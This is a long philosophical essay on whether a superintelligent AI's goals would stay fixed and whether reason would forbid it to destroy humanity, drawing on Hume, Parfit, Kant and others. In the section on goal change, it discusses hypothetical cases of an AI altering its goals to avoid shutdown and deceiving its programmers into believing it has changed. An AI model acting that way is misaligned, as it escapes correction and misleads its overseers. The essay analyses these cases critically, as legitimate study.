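The derivation has exceptions, because sometimes an agent can achieve more of its present goal by giving it up. Häggström imagines that a stronger AI captures the paperclip maximiser and can read its source code. The captor orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If it obeys, the captor will make and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the paperclip maximiser rewrites its goal. Häggström notes that this may not work on an agent whose decision theory makes it immune to blackmail.

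*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) collects other cases. In most of them, the agent expects that changing its goal will serve the old one better, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly see what its goal is.

A promise is the simplest case. An AI may want Alice to cooperate today in return for a reward tomorrow, but once she has cooperated, it has no reason to pay her. If she foresees this, she will refuse. The AI can solve the problem by visibly changing itself so that it hates breaking its word. A similar change can help in a negotiation. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, an agent that would visibly hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80. (Two such agents would both get nothing.)

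In the strangest case, a paperclip maximiser that expects hostile agents to attack it could make itself detest green paperclips. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would increase the total number of paperclips.

These changes can also leave an agent with a goal it would originally have rejected. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each gives equal weight to both products so that the other can trust it. They then meet a powerful AI that wants more thumbtacks and fewer paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because, by their new standard, the extra thumbtacks are worth more than the lost paperclips. The former paperclip maximiser now wants fewer paperclips, although each change was rational at the time. Miller and colleagues suggest that it could have protected itself by making the first change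 in a way that ruled out later changes that were worse by its original standard.

Humanity could benefit from the same mechanism. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser that is no smarter than its programmers and expects them to turn it off. The programmers would not believe a promise to treat them well, so the machine changes its goals to give their desires as much weight as paperclips, and later adds the flourishing of humanity. When it becomes superintelligent, it no longer wants to turn people into paperclips. This would be real moral regard, even though the machine acquired it for the sake of paperclips.

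The story depends on humans being able to check the change while they still have power over the machine. As Miller and colleagues point out, the machine would do even better if it could fool us into thinking it had changed. An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent around would probably have no reason to change. If many equally advanced AIs were instead fighting for scarce resources, they might all give up nearly everything they originally cared about and end up with almost the same goal. That goal would be the one that best helped them survive, and it might not include us.

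An agent can also change its goal by mistake. Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, observes that a perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality itself, so every real agent will sometimes mispredict the effects of its actions. An agent that avoids every action it expects to change its goal might therefore still take one that does. There is no reason to expect such accidents to make a machine kinder.

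Designers may be able to remove an agent's incentive to preserve its current goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes how to construct goals that an agent would let people update. It also sets out conditions under which the agent would have no reason to change its goal itself or to build other agents that resist updates. People could give such an agent a kinder goal, but it would not look for one on its own.

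### Is the derivation circular?

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine could not recognise, by some deeper measure of value, that ecosystems matter more than paperclips, and change its goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then pursue that".

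He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal, which is part of what he was trying to defend. That assumption is false if there are moral truths that motivate every sufficiently intelligent mind. The concession matters because he could use his answer to explain away any change of goal, by saying that the machine's final goal must have allowed for it. The derivation therefore shows how a true paperclip maximiser would behave, but it can't show that any machine we build will be one.

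The obvious reason for doubt is that humans seem to revise even their deepest goals. Dung replies that our final goals may be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, and we don't revise those. He also replies that AI systems may differ from us. He thinks reinforcement learning fixes the goals of many AI systems independently of how well they reason, and this may not be true of humans.

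The reply about drives is weak, because some people starve to death on hunger strike for a political cause. One could say that another drive must have been stronger, but then it is hard to imagine any behaviour that would count as revising a final goal. The reply about AI systems is better, because it depends on facts about how developers train them. But Dung recognises that it is harder to tell what would count as a final goal for systems trained in other ways.

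### Petersen's unfinished goal

Petersen disputes the second step of the derivation, which assumes that the machine already knows what its goal is. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" doesn't specify whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips in a computer simulation. Nor does it specify whether something counts as a paperclip when there is no paper left and nobody to clip it. Programmers can't settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal is.

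A machine seems unable to learn a new final goal, for a reason Petersen calls "Hume's dilemma". If the machine revises its goal to meet some further standard, that standard was its real final goal. If it has no such standard, the revision is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Yet people do seem to learn what they ultimately want. When Scrooge comes to prefer good cheer to money, we think his values have changed and he is better for it.

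Petersen's way out is to use coherence as the standard. An agent can ask how well its beliefs, aims and plans fit together, and adjust any of them to improve the fit. This gives it a way to judge a final goal without having another goal behind it. He then tries to get from coherence to ethics:

- A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves, or it will keep undoing its own plans.
- Software can copy and split itself, so there is no sharp line between an agent's future self and a descendant that carries on its goal.
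- The same connection runs backwards, through earlier versions of the machine to its human designers. The machine will therefore treat their intentions as evidence of what its own goal is, and they wanted useful paperclips.
- There is no sharp line between the designers' goals and those of other people either, so the machine will look for the most coherent combination of everyone's goals. Petersen thinks this plausibly is ethical reasoning.

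The argument is ingenious, but the step back to the designers is doubtful. A woman may know that her parents raised her to be a doctor without taking this as evidence that she really wants to be one. The machine could likewise know exactly what its designers meant and resolve the ambiguity in its goal some other way. If Petersen's machines belong together because they share a goal, people who don't want to become paperclips seem to be outside the group. He replies that while the machine is still working out its goal, there is no settled fact about who shares it, but this helps only if the machine is still undecided when it considers us.

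Petersen himself gives only about a 30 percent chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. He also concedes an exception to his argument in which programmers could specify a paperclip by its exact alloy, shape and size. The machine might then have nothing left to learn about its goal, and we would still be in serious trouble.

### Totschnig's fully autonomous machine

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) thinks Petersen did not need to make this exception, because technical terms depend on scientific theories that can turn out to be wrong. Physicists define the metre by how far light travels in a vacuum in a fraction of a second, so the definition relies on what they believe about light and time. If we were given a goal stated in terms of phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things released, we would have to decide whether to drop the goal or work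 out what the people who set it would have wanted had they known better. A superintelligence might face the same choice about any goal we gave it.

Totschnig is probably right that, however a goal is described, some new discovery could force a machine to reinterpret it. But understanding "paperclip" differently wouldn't necessarily make the machine care about us. It could go from making metal clips to making something stranger, and Totschnig stresses that we can't predict where its reinterpretation would lead.

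Totschnig's main argument is that a general intelligence would accept a goal in the first place only if it seemed valid by the values it recognised. It would understand what goals are, and so would know that a goal has force only if some value or principle supports it. He calls this argument "incontrovertible" and concludes that we need not fear a paperclip maximiser, but also that we can't hope to control a superintelligence by giving it the right goal.

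The argument is easy to dispute, because an agent can understand what would justify a goal without needing a justification to pursue it. Many people keep up habits they think are pointless. A machine could be an expert on theories of value and still make paperclips because that is what it does. Totschnig needs to explain why the lack of a justification would stop the machine, and its general understanding of the world is not enough to explain this. Dennis finds it hard to imagine a superintelligence with such a rigid idea of its goal, but she rightly adds that failing to imagine something doesn't prove it can't exist.

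She also doubts that a fully autonomous agent must be able to change its final goal. Suppose a machine has the fixed goal of serving humanity. It makes paperclips while people need them and turns to something else when there are enough. Most people would call that machine autonomous. Its flexibility would come from its broad final goal, and a harmful goal could be just as broad.

### Minds without a settled goal

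The derivation seems sound for an agent that has one clear goal and judges the future by it. We can infer much less from it about a mind that has no explicit goal and is pulled in several directions, as humans are. Totschnig reports that defenders of goal preservation attribute our changes of heart to this messiness and expect that engineers can program AI systems more cleanly. But if training gives the first superintelligences a jumble of tendencies, the defenders' own explanation suggests that these machines might change as we do.

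A version of the second step still holds for such a mind. When it asks what it should want, it can judge the answer only by what it already cares about and by how it reasons. Suppose it likes making paperclips and dislikes seeing people suffer. If it notices that making paperclips causes suffering, it might give up paperclips, or it might train itself to stop minding the suffering. Its choice could depend on which motive is stronger, or just on which it happens to examine first. If it had no concern for people, resolving conflicts among its motives would make it more consistent but would give it no obvious reason to spare us.

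Such a mind might also come to guard its values as it becomes more coherent. In the online discussion of the timing problem, one commenter thought it likely that people will build AI systems that care about their goals the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. Gandhi would have refused a pill that made him want to kill. The commenter argued that humans are roughly like this, that current AI systems seem to be a bit like this too, and that nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that are not.

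### Several places to stop

Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, pictures all possible final goals as points in a space. As an agent reflects and revises its goal, it moves through the space until it reaches a goal it no longer wants to change. If the orthogonality thesis is right, nearly every point is a possible end point, but if every intelligent mind discovers and obeys one true morality, only one point is. Häggström points out that the number of end points could also be somewhere in between, or that there could be none, and agents would then go on changing their goals forever.

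If reflection has several possible end points, where an agent finishes would depend on where it starts. A machine that begins with a little concern for everyone might notice that it treats similar people differently, correct this, and end up caring about everyone equally. A machine that begins with concern only for its owner might remove every exception to that loyalty and become completely devoted to that one person. Both could be equally intelligent and consistent, and neither would see a reason to become like the other.

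Developers would then have less freedom to choose a machine's goals than the orthogonality thesis suggests, but they might not have to get the goals exactly right. They would need to identify which end points are good for us and start the machine in the "basin of attraction" of one of them, the set of starting points that lead there. Reflection would correct small mistakes in the machine's original goals, unless it started near the edge of the basin, where a small mistake could send it to an end point incompatible with our survival.

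## Desires and whether reason can condemn them

If some goals are irrational in themselves, a mind that reasons well enough should give them up, whatever it wanted at the start. Wiping out humanity to make paperclips looks like such a goal. But Hume argued that no goal is irrational in itself, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He saw nothing contrary to reason in preferring "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". He added that it would not be contrary to reason to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest unease, so he was not defending selfishness. He thought that we can work out by reasoning how to get what we want, but not what to want in the end.

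### Hume's argument

Hume held that we use reason only to work out relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and to discover what causes what. Neither makes anyone act without a desire. A merchant adds up his account with someone because he wants to know what sum will settle it. If he didn't care about settling it, the correct total would make no difference to what he did. Hume inferred that reason cannot hold a desire back either, because only an opposing impulse could do that, and reason alone produces no impulses.

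Hume then argued that a desire cannot be mistaken. He took truth to be agreement between an idea and the thing it represents. The belief that a bridge is safe represents the bridge, so it is false if the bridge is about to collapse. Hume thought that a "passion", his word for desires and emotions, does not represent anything and so cannot be false. He wrote that his anger no more refers to some other object than does his being thirsty, or sick, or more than five feet tall.

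He allowed only two senses in which we may call a desire or emotion unreasonable:

- It rests on a belief in something that does not exist, as when a man is afraid of a burglar and there is no burglar.
- It leads someone to choose means that will not achieve the end.

Even then, Hume thought that, strictly speaking, the fault lies in the judgment. The desire usually goes away once the person sees the mistake, as when someone wants a piece of fruit and then learns that it tastes bad. The paperclip maximiser need not make either kind of mistake, since it can know everything about the people it kills and its methods work.

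The claim that passions represent nothing is hard to believe, since anger is usually about someone and a desire for paperclips is about paperclips. An example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) suggests a better version of the claim. A man goes round a shop with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The man buys margarine. If the detective wrote "butter", the detective's list is wrong, but if the shopper's own list says "butter", the mistake is in what he bought. Beliefs are like the detective's list, and desires are like the shopper's. A desire for a world full of paperclips is about the world, but it isn't false just because the world doesn't match it.

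Even with this repair, Hume moves too quickly from "a desire can't be false" to "a desire can't be contrary to reason". Plans can't be true or false either, yet it is irrational to plan to be in both Paris and Tokyo at noon tomorrow. Reason might find some other fault in a desire, but Hume's opponents have to say what it is.

Hume also explained why so many people think that reason restrains us. He thought that some desires, such as benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children, are so calm that we hardly feel them. Reasoning is calm too, so we mistake these desires for reason. This may be part of why people expect a superintelligence to be kind. When they picture a clear-headed person deciding not to kill, they are probably picturing someone who has these calm desires, but a machine could be just as clear-headed and have none of them.

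### From "is" to "ought"

Later in the *Treatise*, Hume complained that writers on morality begin with claims about what is the case and suddenly move to claims about what people ought to do, without explaining the step. Philosophers now usually draw the lesson that no conclusion about what anyone ought to do follows logically from facts alone. A machine might know that its plan would kill eight billion people and that nearly all of them want to live. To conclude that it ought not to carry out the plan, it would need a further premise, such as that one ought not to kill people who want to live, and more facts about people would not supply that premise.

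There are exceptions to the rule that facts alone don't imply moral conclusions, but they don't help much. From "the Sun is yellow" it follows that either the Sun is yellow or murder is wrong, which gives nobody any guidance. The philosopher John Searle offered a more serious example. If Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars, he placed himself under an obligation, so he ought to pay. The inference seems right by the rules of promising, but someone who doesn't care about those rules can accept it and still not pay.

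The gap rules out the idea that a mind could reach morality just by learning enough science and reasoning without mistakes. It doesn't show that there are no moral truths. A superintelligence might know a basic moral premise in some other way, as people seem to know that 2 + 2 = 4 without running experiments.

### What decision theory forbids

Decision theorists are stricter than Hume, because they count some combinations of preferences as irrational even when every belief is true. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known list of requirements for rational preferences. These requirements apply to preferences between gambles, which assign a probability to each possible outcome.

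- **Completeness.** Given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability at which it is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble between A and C.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers A to B, it still prefers A when there is some fixed chance that it will get C instead, whichever it chooses.

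Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent meets all four requirements exactly when one can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by how likely each outcome is. The utilities only summarise what the agent prefers and do not measure how good an outcome is for anyone.

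The usual defence of transitivity illustrates what "irrational" means here. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, juice to tea and coffee to juice might pay a penny to swap his coffee for tea, another to swap the tea for juice, and a third to swap the juice for coffee. He ends up with the drink he started with and is three pence poorer, so his preferences have left him worse off by his own standards.

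Now take a machine that slightly prefers a world with humans in it but hates to wait. Its utilities are:

- Humanity survives and the machine does not have to wait: 10
- Humanity dies out and the machine does not have to wait: 9
- Humanity survives and the machine has to wait for one second: 0

This machine would exterminate us to save a second, yet it meets all four requirements. Its preferences are complete because every gamble over these outcomes has an expected utility, and any two expected utilities are either equal or one is larger. Its preferences are transitive because the ordering of numbers is transitive.

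Continuity requires a probability p at which the machine is indifferent between certain human extinction and a gamble that gives its best outcome with probability p and its worst outcome otherwise. That means 10p + 0(1 − p) = 9, so p is 0.9. The machine would therefore accept human extinction to avoid more than a 10 percent risk of waiting.

To test independence, suppose someone tosses a coin after the machine chooses between extinction and the wait. On heads, the machine gets what it chose. On tails, it gets its best outcome either way. Choosing extinction is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 10 = 9.5, and choosing the wait is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the machine still prefers extinction. Changing the outcome on tails wouldn't alter that preference, because it would change both values by the same amount.

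An agent that maximises expected utility satisfies the axioms whatever utilities it gives to the outcomes, so the axioms can't rule out any ranking of outcomes, however horrible.

The coherence axioms do rule out some attitudes that many people would admire. Imagine a woman who would like a coffee but would never accept any chance of human extinction to get one. She prefers coffee to no coffee, and no coffee to extinction. Continuity requires that there be some probability at which she is indifferent between going without coffee and a gamble between coffee and extinction. There is no such probability for her, so she violates the axiom. Some would take this as a reason to doubt continuity. Either way, the example gives no support to the hope that coherence will make a superintelligence protect us, because the impatient machine satisfies the axioms and this woman does not.

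The philosopher John Broome has questioned whether decision theory can stay neutral about what people want. The man with the circular tastes could insist that juice he chose over tea is a different outcome from juice he turned down for coffee. His preferences would then no longer form a circle, and anyone could avoid violating the axioms in the same way. To prevent this, a decision theorist has to hold that some differences are not worth caring about, which is a judgment about what it is rational to want.

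If Broome is right, even coherence depends on a few such judgments. But the impatient machine's preferences are coherent without redescribing the outcomes. To condemn it, we would have to judge that human extinction matters more than a second's wait, which is a much bigger assumption than that juice is juice.

### Williams on reasons

Williams (1979), in *Internal and external reasons*, argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from motives they already have. He therefore disagreed with the claim that everyone, whether or not their preferences are coherent, has a reason not to exterminate humanity.

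On this view, the motives that can give someone reasons include loyalties, projects and emotional reactions as well as desires, and they need not be selfish. A desire based on a false belief doesn't give someone a reason to act. For example, a man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink from a bottle of petrol that he thinks is gin. Deliberation can also change what someone wants, since a person who vividly imagines what a plan would involve may lose the desire to carry it out.

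Williams's main example comes from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family insist that he should join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. His family might say that he has a reason to enlist whatever he happens to want. Williams called this an "external" reason and argued that there are none:

1. If something is a reason for Owen to enlist, it must be possible for him to act on it, and it would then help explain why he enlisted.
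2. Only something that motivates Owen can explain what he does intentionally.
3. So the family must mean that if Owen deliberated rationally, he would come to want to enlist, whatever he wanted before.
4. But deliberation has to start from some motive, and none of Owen's leads there.

Williams thought we could still sensibly call a man cruel, selfish or inconsiderate. But he thought we were bluffing if we also insisted that the man must be irrational, when nothing in his motives would lead him to act differently. On this view, a machine that wanted only paperclips would have no reason to spare us for our own sake.

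Williams's account is more hopeful if the machine is less single-minded. He saw no fixed boundaries between rational thought, inspiration and conversion, so nobody can list in advance everything a mind might come to want by deliberating. A superintelligence with a humanlike mixture of motives might develop moral regard for us, though nothing guarantees it.

The third step is the weak point. An opponent can say that Owen's family mean only that his enlisting would be justified, and that this doesn't depend on what he would want after deliberating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) compares reasons for action with reasons for belief. A husband with overwhelming evidence that his wife is cheating has reason to believe it, however much he wants not to. Perhaps other people's suffering can likewise be a reason for action, whatever a killer wants. Defenders of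 Williams answer that belief aims at truth while action aims at satisfying some desire, but this is close to assuming what they need to prove.

### Foot on villainy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a conflict between three claims that many people find plausible:

- An agent has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve one of the agent's desires.
- If an act is morally wrong, the agent has a reason not to do it.
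- Some acts are wrong whatever the agent wants.

Suppose that ordering a genocide served some of Hitler's desires and frustrated none of them. The first claim then implies that he had no reason not to order it, and the second implies that ordering it was not wrong, which contradicts the third. So at least one of the claims is false. Many philosophers reject the first because they are sure that Hitler had reason not to do what he did.

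In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives*, Philippa Foot (1972) argued that an act can be wrong even if the person doing it has no reason to avoid it. "Hypothetical imperative" is Kant's term for an instruction that tells people what to do if they have a certain aim, such as "leave now if you want to catch the train". Someone who doesn't want to catch the train can ignore it. Most philosophers thought that moral rules are different, because "don't murder" applies even to people who want to murder.

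Foot pointed out that rules of etiquette apply to people in the same way. If a party requires ties, the rule still applies to a guest who doesn't care about etiquette. But Foot observed that he might be right to say he has no reason to obey it. So the fact that a rule applies to everyone doesn't show that everyone has a reason to follow it. Moral rules feel more binding than rules about ties, but that could be because people teach them to children more strictly.

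Foot held that people act irrationally when they defeat their own purposes, and that immoral people need not do that. She concluded that a man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". On this view, moral people are like volunteers who fight for justice because they care about it, and a superintelligence that did not care about justice would not be irrational if it declined to join them.

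Foot later abandoned this position. Still, anyone who thinks that ignoring morality is always irrational has to explain what moral rules have that rules of etiquette lack.

### Indifference to future Tuesdays

The best-known counterexample to Hume comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a passage that Bostrom quotes. Parfit imagined a man who cares greatly about the quality of his future experiences, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds what happens to him as much as anyone would. But when he plans ahead, he always prefers "great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day".

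The man makes neither of the mistakes Hume describes. He knows how much the operation will hurt, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is only a calendar convention. His way of avoiding pain on other days works. When he plans, he can also rank the possible outcomes as consistently as the impatient machine does. But his preference still seems plainly irrational. If it is, the fault must lie in what he prefers, and reason can condemn a desire for its content.

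Williams would have had to resist this. The encyclopedia article *Internal and external reasons* (Harrison and Craig, 1998) reports that he applied his theory to prudence too. On his view, I have a reason to give the distant future as much weight as the near future only if I happen to be prudent. This is harder to accept than his claim about morality. Someone who will visit Israel in six months and regret not knowing any Hebrew seems to have a reason to start learning now, even if she doesn't yet care about that regret.

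Sharon Street replied to Parfit in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. As Richard Chappell explains in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she thought the man seems obviously irrational only until we imagine him in detail, which we can do in two ways.

In one, his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he plots to make himself suffer the next day, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the plot, almost as if a different agent took over his body once a week. That is a bizarre way to live, but it looks more like a conflict between two people than one person's error.

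In the other, he keeps the same preferences all week, including on Tuesdays. Street called this man Indy and suggested that some strange evolutionary history might have produced him. When he is in pain on a Tuesday, he stays calm and detached, like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. He is fully coherent, never regrets his choices and doesn't really suffer from them. He would be very strange, but it is no longer clear that he is making a mistake.

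Chappell objects that Indy is not really indifferent to Tuesdays. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday. He responds to a difference in how the pain feels, and anyone might sensibly prefer pain that doesn't bother them.

To remove this difference, Chappell imagines a machine that can produce any experience. Indy must choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. The machine will ensure that the Tuesday suffering feels as bad as it would on any other day, if necessary by making him believe it is Wednesday. If he picks Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, but if he picks Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man.

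This is a good objection to the version with Indy, but it doesn't settle the matter. That version also departs from Parfit's description of a man who minds the pain when it comes. Once Chappell removes every false belief and every difference in how the pain feels, all that remains is the strong impression that choosing more suffering because of the day of the week is crazy. Street can accept that nearly all of us have this impression and explain it by our inability to imagine wanting such a thing. Parfit seems more likely to be right about this case, since a theory on which nothing is wrong with the man's choice leaves out much of what we ordinarily mean by "rational". People who start with Hume's view will weigh this differently.

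Even if Parfit is right about the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, it doesn't follow that a superintelligence would be irrational to cause human extinction. The man seems irrational because he treats two equally bad pains differently for no good reason. A paperclip maximiser treats all pains alike, since it gives no weight to anyone's pain on any day. To call it irrational, one would have to claim that reason requires every agent to care about pain, including the pain of others. Parfit's example makes that claim easier to take seriously but does not establish it.

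### Two meanings of "killing is irrational"

People can agree on what Parfit's man believes and how well his preferences fit together, yet disagree about whether he is rational, because they are using two ideas of rationality. On one, being rational means having coherent beliefs, preferences and choices. On the other, it means responding to good reasons, including reasons to want some things and not others. Parfit's man can rank his options coherently when he makes his plans, but if pain gives everyone a reason to avoid it, he ignores a good reason whenever he schedules pain for a Tuesday.

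If rationality is coherence, "killing is irrational" means that killing conflicts with something else the killer believes or wants. This is true of many human killers, such as a man who kills in a rage and loses everything he cares about. Whether it is true of a superintelligence depends on what else the machine wants, and it is false of the impatient machine.

If rationality is responding to good reasons, the same sentence means that the reasons against killing outweigh the reasons for it, and that the killer fails to respond to them. This could be true of every possible killer, including the impatient machine. But being irrational in this sense would not make the machine any less dangerous. As Bostrom remarks of Parfit's man, an agent can be insensitive to objective reasons and still have impeccable instrumental rationality.

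Anyone who infers mercy from rationality in this sense must therefore argue that a very capable mind would also respond to good reasons. The argument has some appeal, because a superintelligence would discover truths of mathematics and physics that no human knows, and it would be odd if it missed only the truths about what is worth wanting. But mistakes in mathematics often lead to contradictions, and mistakes in physics often lead to failed predictions. A coherent preference for human extinction need not lead to either, so the machine might never get any sign that something was wrong.

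Kantian philosophers have tried to show that killers always contradict themselves. If that were true, killing would be irrational even by the standard of coherence, and the argument from rationality would not need this link.

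## Consistency arguments that killing is irrational

Moral rationalism is the view that acting immorally is always a failure of reason. Some of its defenders have tried to prove this from consistency alone, without assuming that a killer cares about anyone else. If such a proof worked, Hume would be wrong that reason cannot condemn an end. A superintelligence could then reject exterminating humanity for the same reason that it rejects 2 + 2 = 5, without needing any sympathy for us. Kant made the most famous attempt, and the American philosophers Alan Gewirth and Christine Korsgaard made the best-known modern ones.

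### Kant's universal law test

Kant thought that one basic principle of morality applies to every rational being, whatever it happens to want. He called it the categorical imperative and stated it in several ways. The "formula of universal law" tells people to act only on a maxim that they can at the same time will to be a universal law. A maxim is the principle behind an action, including its purpose, such as "when I need money, I will borrow it and falsely promise to repay it". For killing, the argument runs roughly like this:

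1. If my reason for doing something is good enough, it must be good enough for anyone in the same situation.
2. So I can rationally act on a maxim only if I can consistently will that everyone act on it.
3. Nobody can consistently will that everyone kill when it is convenient. *(disputed)*
4. Therefore it is irrational to kill for convenience.

Kant described two ways in which a maxim can fail the test. Philosophers call the failure a "contradiction in conception" when we cannot conceive of a world in which everyone acts on the maxim, and a "contradiction in the will" when we can conceive of that world but cannot consistently will it. Kant's example of the second is a prosperous man who decides never to help anyone. A world in which no one helps is conceivable, but he is bound to need help himself at some point, so by willing that world he would deprive himself of something he will want.

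The false promise produces a contradiction in conception. If everyone who needed money made such promises, lenders would stop believing them. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, reads this as a practical contradiction. The borrower wants to get money by making a promise, but he also wills a world in which promises no longer get anyone money, so he wills the defeat of his own purpose. On her reading, people fail the test when their methods work only because most others don't use them. An AI that made its makers a false promise to behave well would also fail.

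Hegel objected that a world without such practices contains no contradiction. Korsgaard agrees, but replies that the borrower plans to use a promise in that world, so he needs promises to exist and work.

She also points out that, for Kant, the borrower does not contradict himself just by lying. The contradiction appears only when we imagine everyone acting as he does, so the argument has to show that a rational agent must care about that contradiction. She compares reasons to causes. If one event is sufficient to cause another, the connection must hold every time, and if my purpose is a sufficient reason for an action, the connection must hold for everyone. This supports step 1, but step 2 goes further. A tennis player can think that anyone in her position would have a good reason to aim for the far corner and still not be willing to have her opponent do it.

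### Why killing is harder to rule out

Korsgaard discusses the philosopher Paul Dietrichson's example of a mother who resolves to kill any baby of hers that weighs less than six pounds. To give the killer a purpose, Korsgaard changes the maxim to killing children who cry at night more than average, in order to get enough sleep. All parents could act on this maxim and still get their sleep. Killing works however many people do it, because it depends only on the laws of nature, whereas promising is a practice that exists only while most people follow its rules.

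Barbara Herman noticed in *Murder and Mayhem* (1989) that Kant's ethics says very little about violence, apart from suicide. Kleingeld (2018), in *A Contradiction of the Right Kind*, sets out the problem that Herman found when she tested the maxim of killing whenever that is necessary to get what one wants. A world in which everyone acted on it would be violent and thinly populated, but we can conceive of it perfectly well. As Herman put it, "Hobbes described it in some detail". (Thomas Hobbes thought that life without a government would be a war of everyone against everyone.)

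Korsgaard still finds a practical contradiction in some murders. Suppose you are second in line for a job and consider killing the person ahead of you. If everyone got jobs this way, someone who wanted yours would kill you, and you have to be alive to have a job. More generally, she argues that to want something is to want to be secure in having it, and nobody would be secure in having anything if violence were the normal way to get things. She admits that this doesn't cover killing out of hatred or revenge, because that killer wants only the victim's death, which he would get even if everyone did the same.

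The paperclip maximiser is an even harder case. Its maxim is something like "kill whenever that leads to more paperclips". If everyone acted on this maxim, everyone would be helping to increase the number of paperclips, which would serve the machine's goal better than almost anything else could. Someone might kill the machine itself, but only when that led to more paperclips.

Korsgaard writes that Kant's view best handles the temptation to make an exception of oneself. The paperclip maximiser makes no such exception, since it would sacrifice itself as readily as it would sacrifice us.

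### A being that needs no help

Herman thought that killing for convenience fails the other half of the test. If I want anything, I must want to remain able to act, and so I must want other people to treat my existence as a limit on what they may do. People would not treat it that way in a world where everyone killed for convenience, so I cannot will that world without contradicting myself.

This solution worried her because Kant links contradictions in the will to duties that leave us some freedom in how to fulfil them. We may sometimes decline to help others, for example, as long as we do not make it a policy never to help. It seemed to follow that we may sometimes kill, as long as we do not make killing a policy.

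Kleingeld replies that this confuses two ways of not helping. A medical student committed to helping others may help nobody for a week while she studies for exams. She has put her commitment on hold, but she isn't acting on the maxim of never helping anyone, which Kant forbids without exception. If the maxim of killing for convenience fails the test, nobody may ever act on it either. This solves Herman's problem, but Kleingeld assumes without argument that the maxim produces a contradiction in the will, which leaves open whether it would do so for a superintelligence.

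Kant's argument about helping applies to someone who might need help, and Herman's applies to someone others could kill. A superintelligence that no longer needed humans and that humans could not harm would lose nothing if every human adopted the maxim of killing for convenience.

Kantians can answer that the test does not depend on who is strongest now. "Everyone" includes other machines, and a stronger one might appear. The machine would have to consistently will to live in a world where that stronger machine killed it for convenience. This is a good answer if the machine wants to survive and can't rule out rivals, but the machine might act on a narrower maxim, such as "remove much less intelligent creatures when they are in the way". People who build roads over ants' nests act on something like this. If everyone acted on it, the most intelligent being would be safe. Kantians object to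 maxims tailored to pass the test, but the machine might really follow this one.

The machine might also value its own survival only as a means to making paperclips. Korsgaard suggests that every will may have certain purposes, such as being effective and being free to take up new ends, but she leaves open exactly which purposes these are and how one could show it. Freedom to take up new ends is an especially doubtful candidate, because an agent with one fixed final goal has a reason to avoid acquiring others.

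### Treating people as ends

Under another of Kant's formulas, the formula of humanity, we must always treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. "Humanity" here means the capacity to set ends for oneself by reasoning, so a rational machine could have it too. According to Korsgaard, this formula easily explains why killing out of hatred or revenge is wrong.

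It also rules out what the paperclip maximiser does. If the machine turns a woman into raw material, it treats her merely as a means. If she is only in its way, it may not be using her, but it still fails to treat her as an end. Kleingeld mentions a similar killer, who wants to remove an obstacle that happens to be a person in a coma, to question the idea that killing for convenience always targets the victim's agency.

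The formula therefore gives the right verdict, but we still need a proof that every rational agent must accept it. Kant's argument in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) is very short:

1. Every rational being necessarily thinks of its own existence as an end in itself.
2. Every other rational being thinks of its own existence this way on the same grounds.
3. So every rational being must treat all the others as ends. *(disputed)*

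The first two steps show that you and I are similar, but they don't obviously give me a reason to value you. All parents may think of their own child as irreplaceable, and on the same grounds, but it doesn't follow that each must value all the other children in the same way. Gewirth and Korsgaard each try to show how the similarity between us gives me a reason to value you.

### Gewirth's argument from purpose to rights

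In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Gewirth tried to derive morality from something that no agent can deny, which is that it acts for purposes. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, summarises the argument in steps that we can simplify as follows:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good, at least by my own standards.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
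4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
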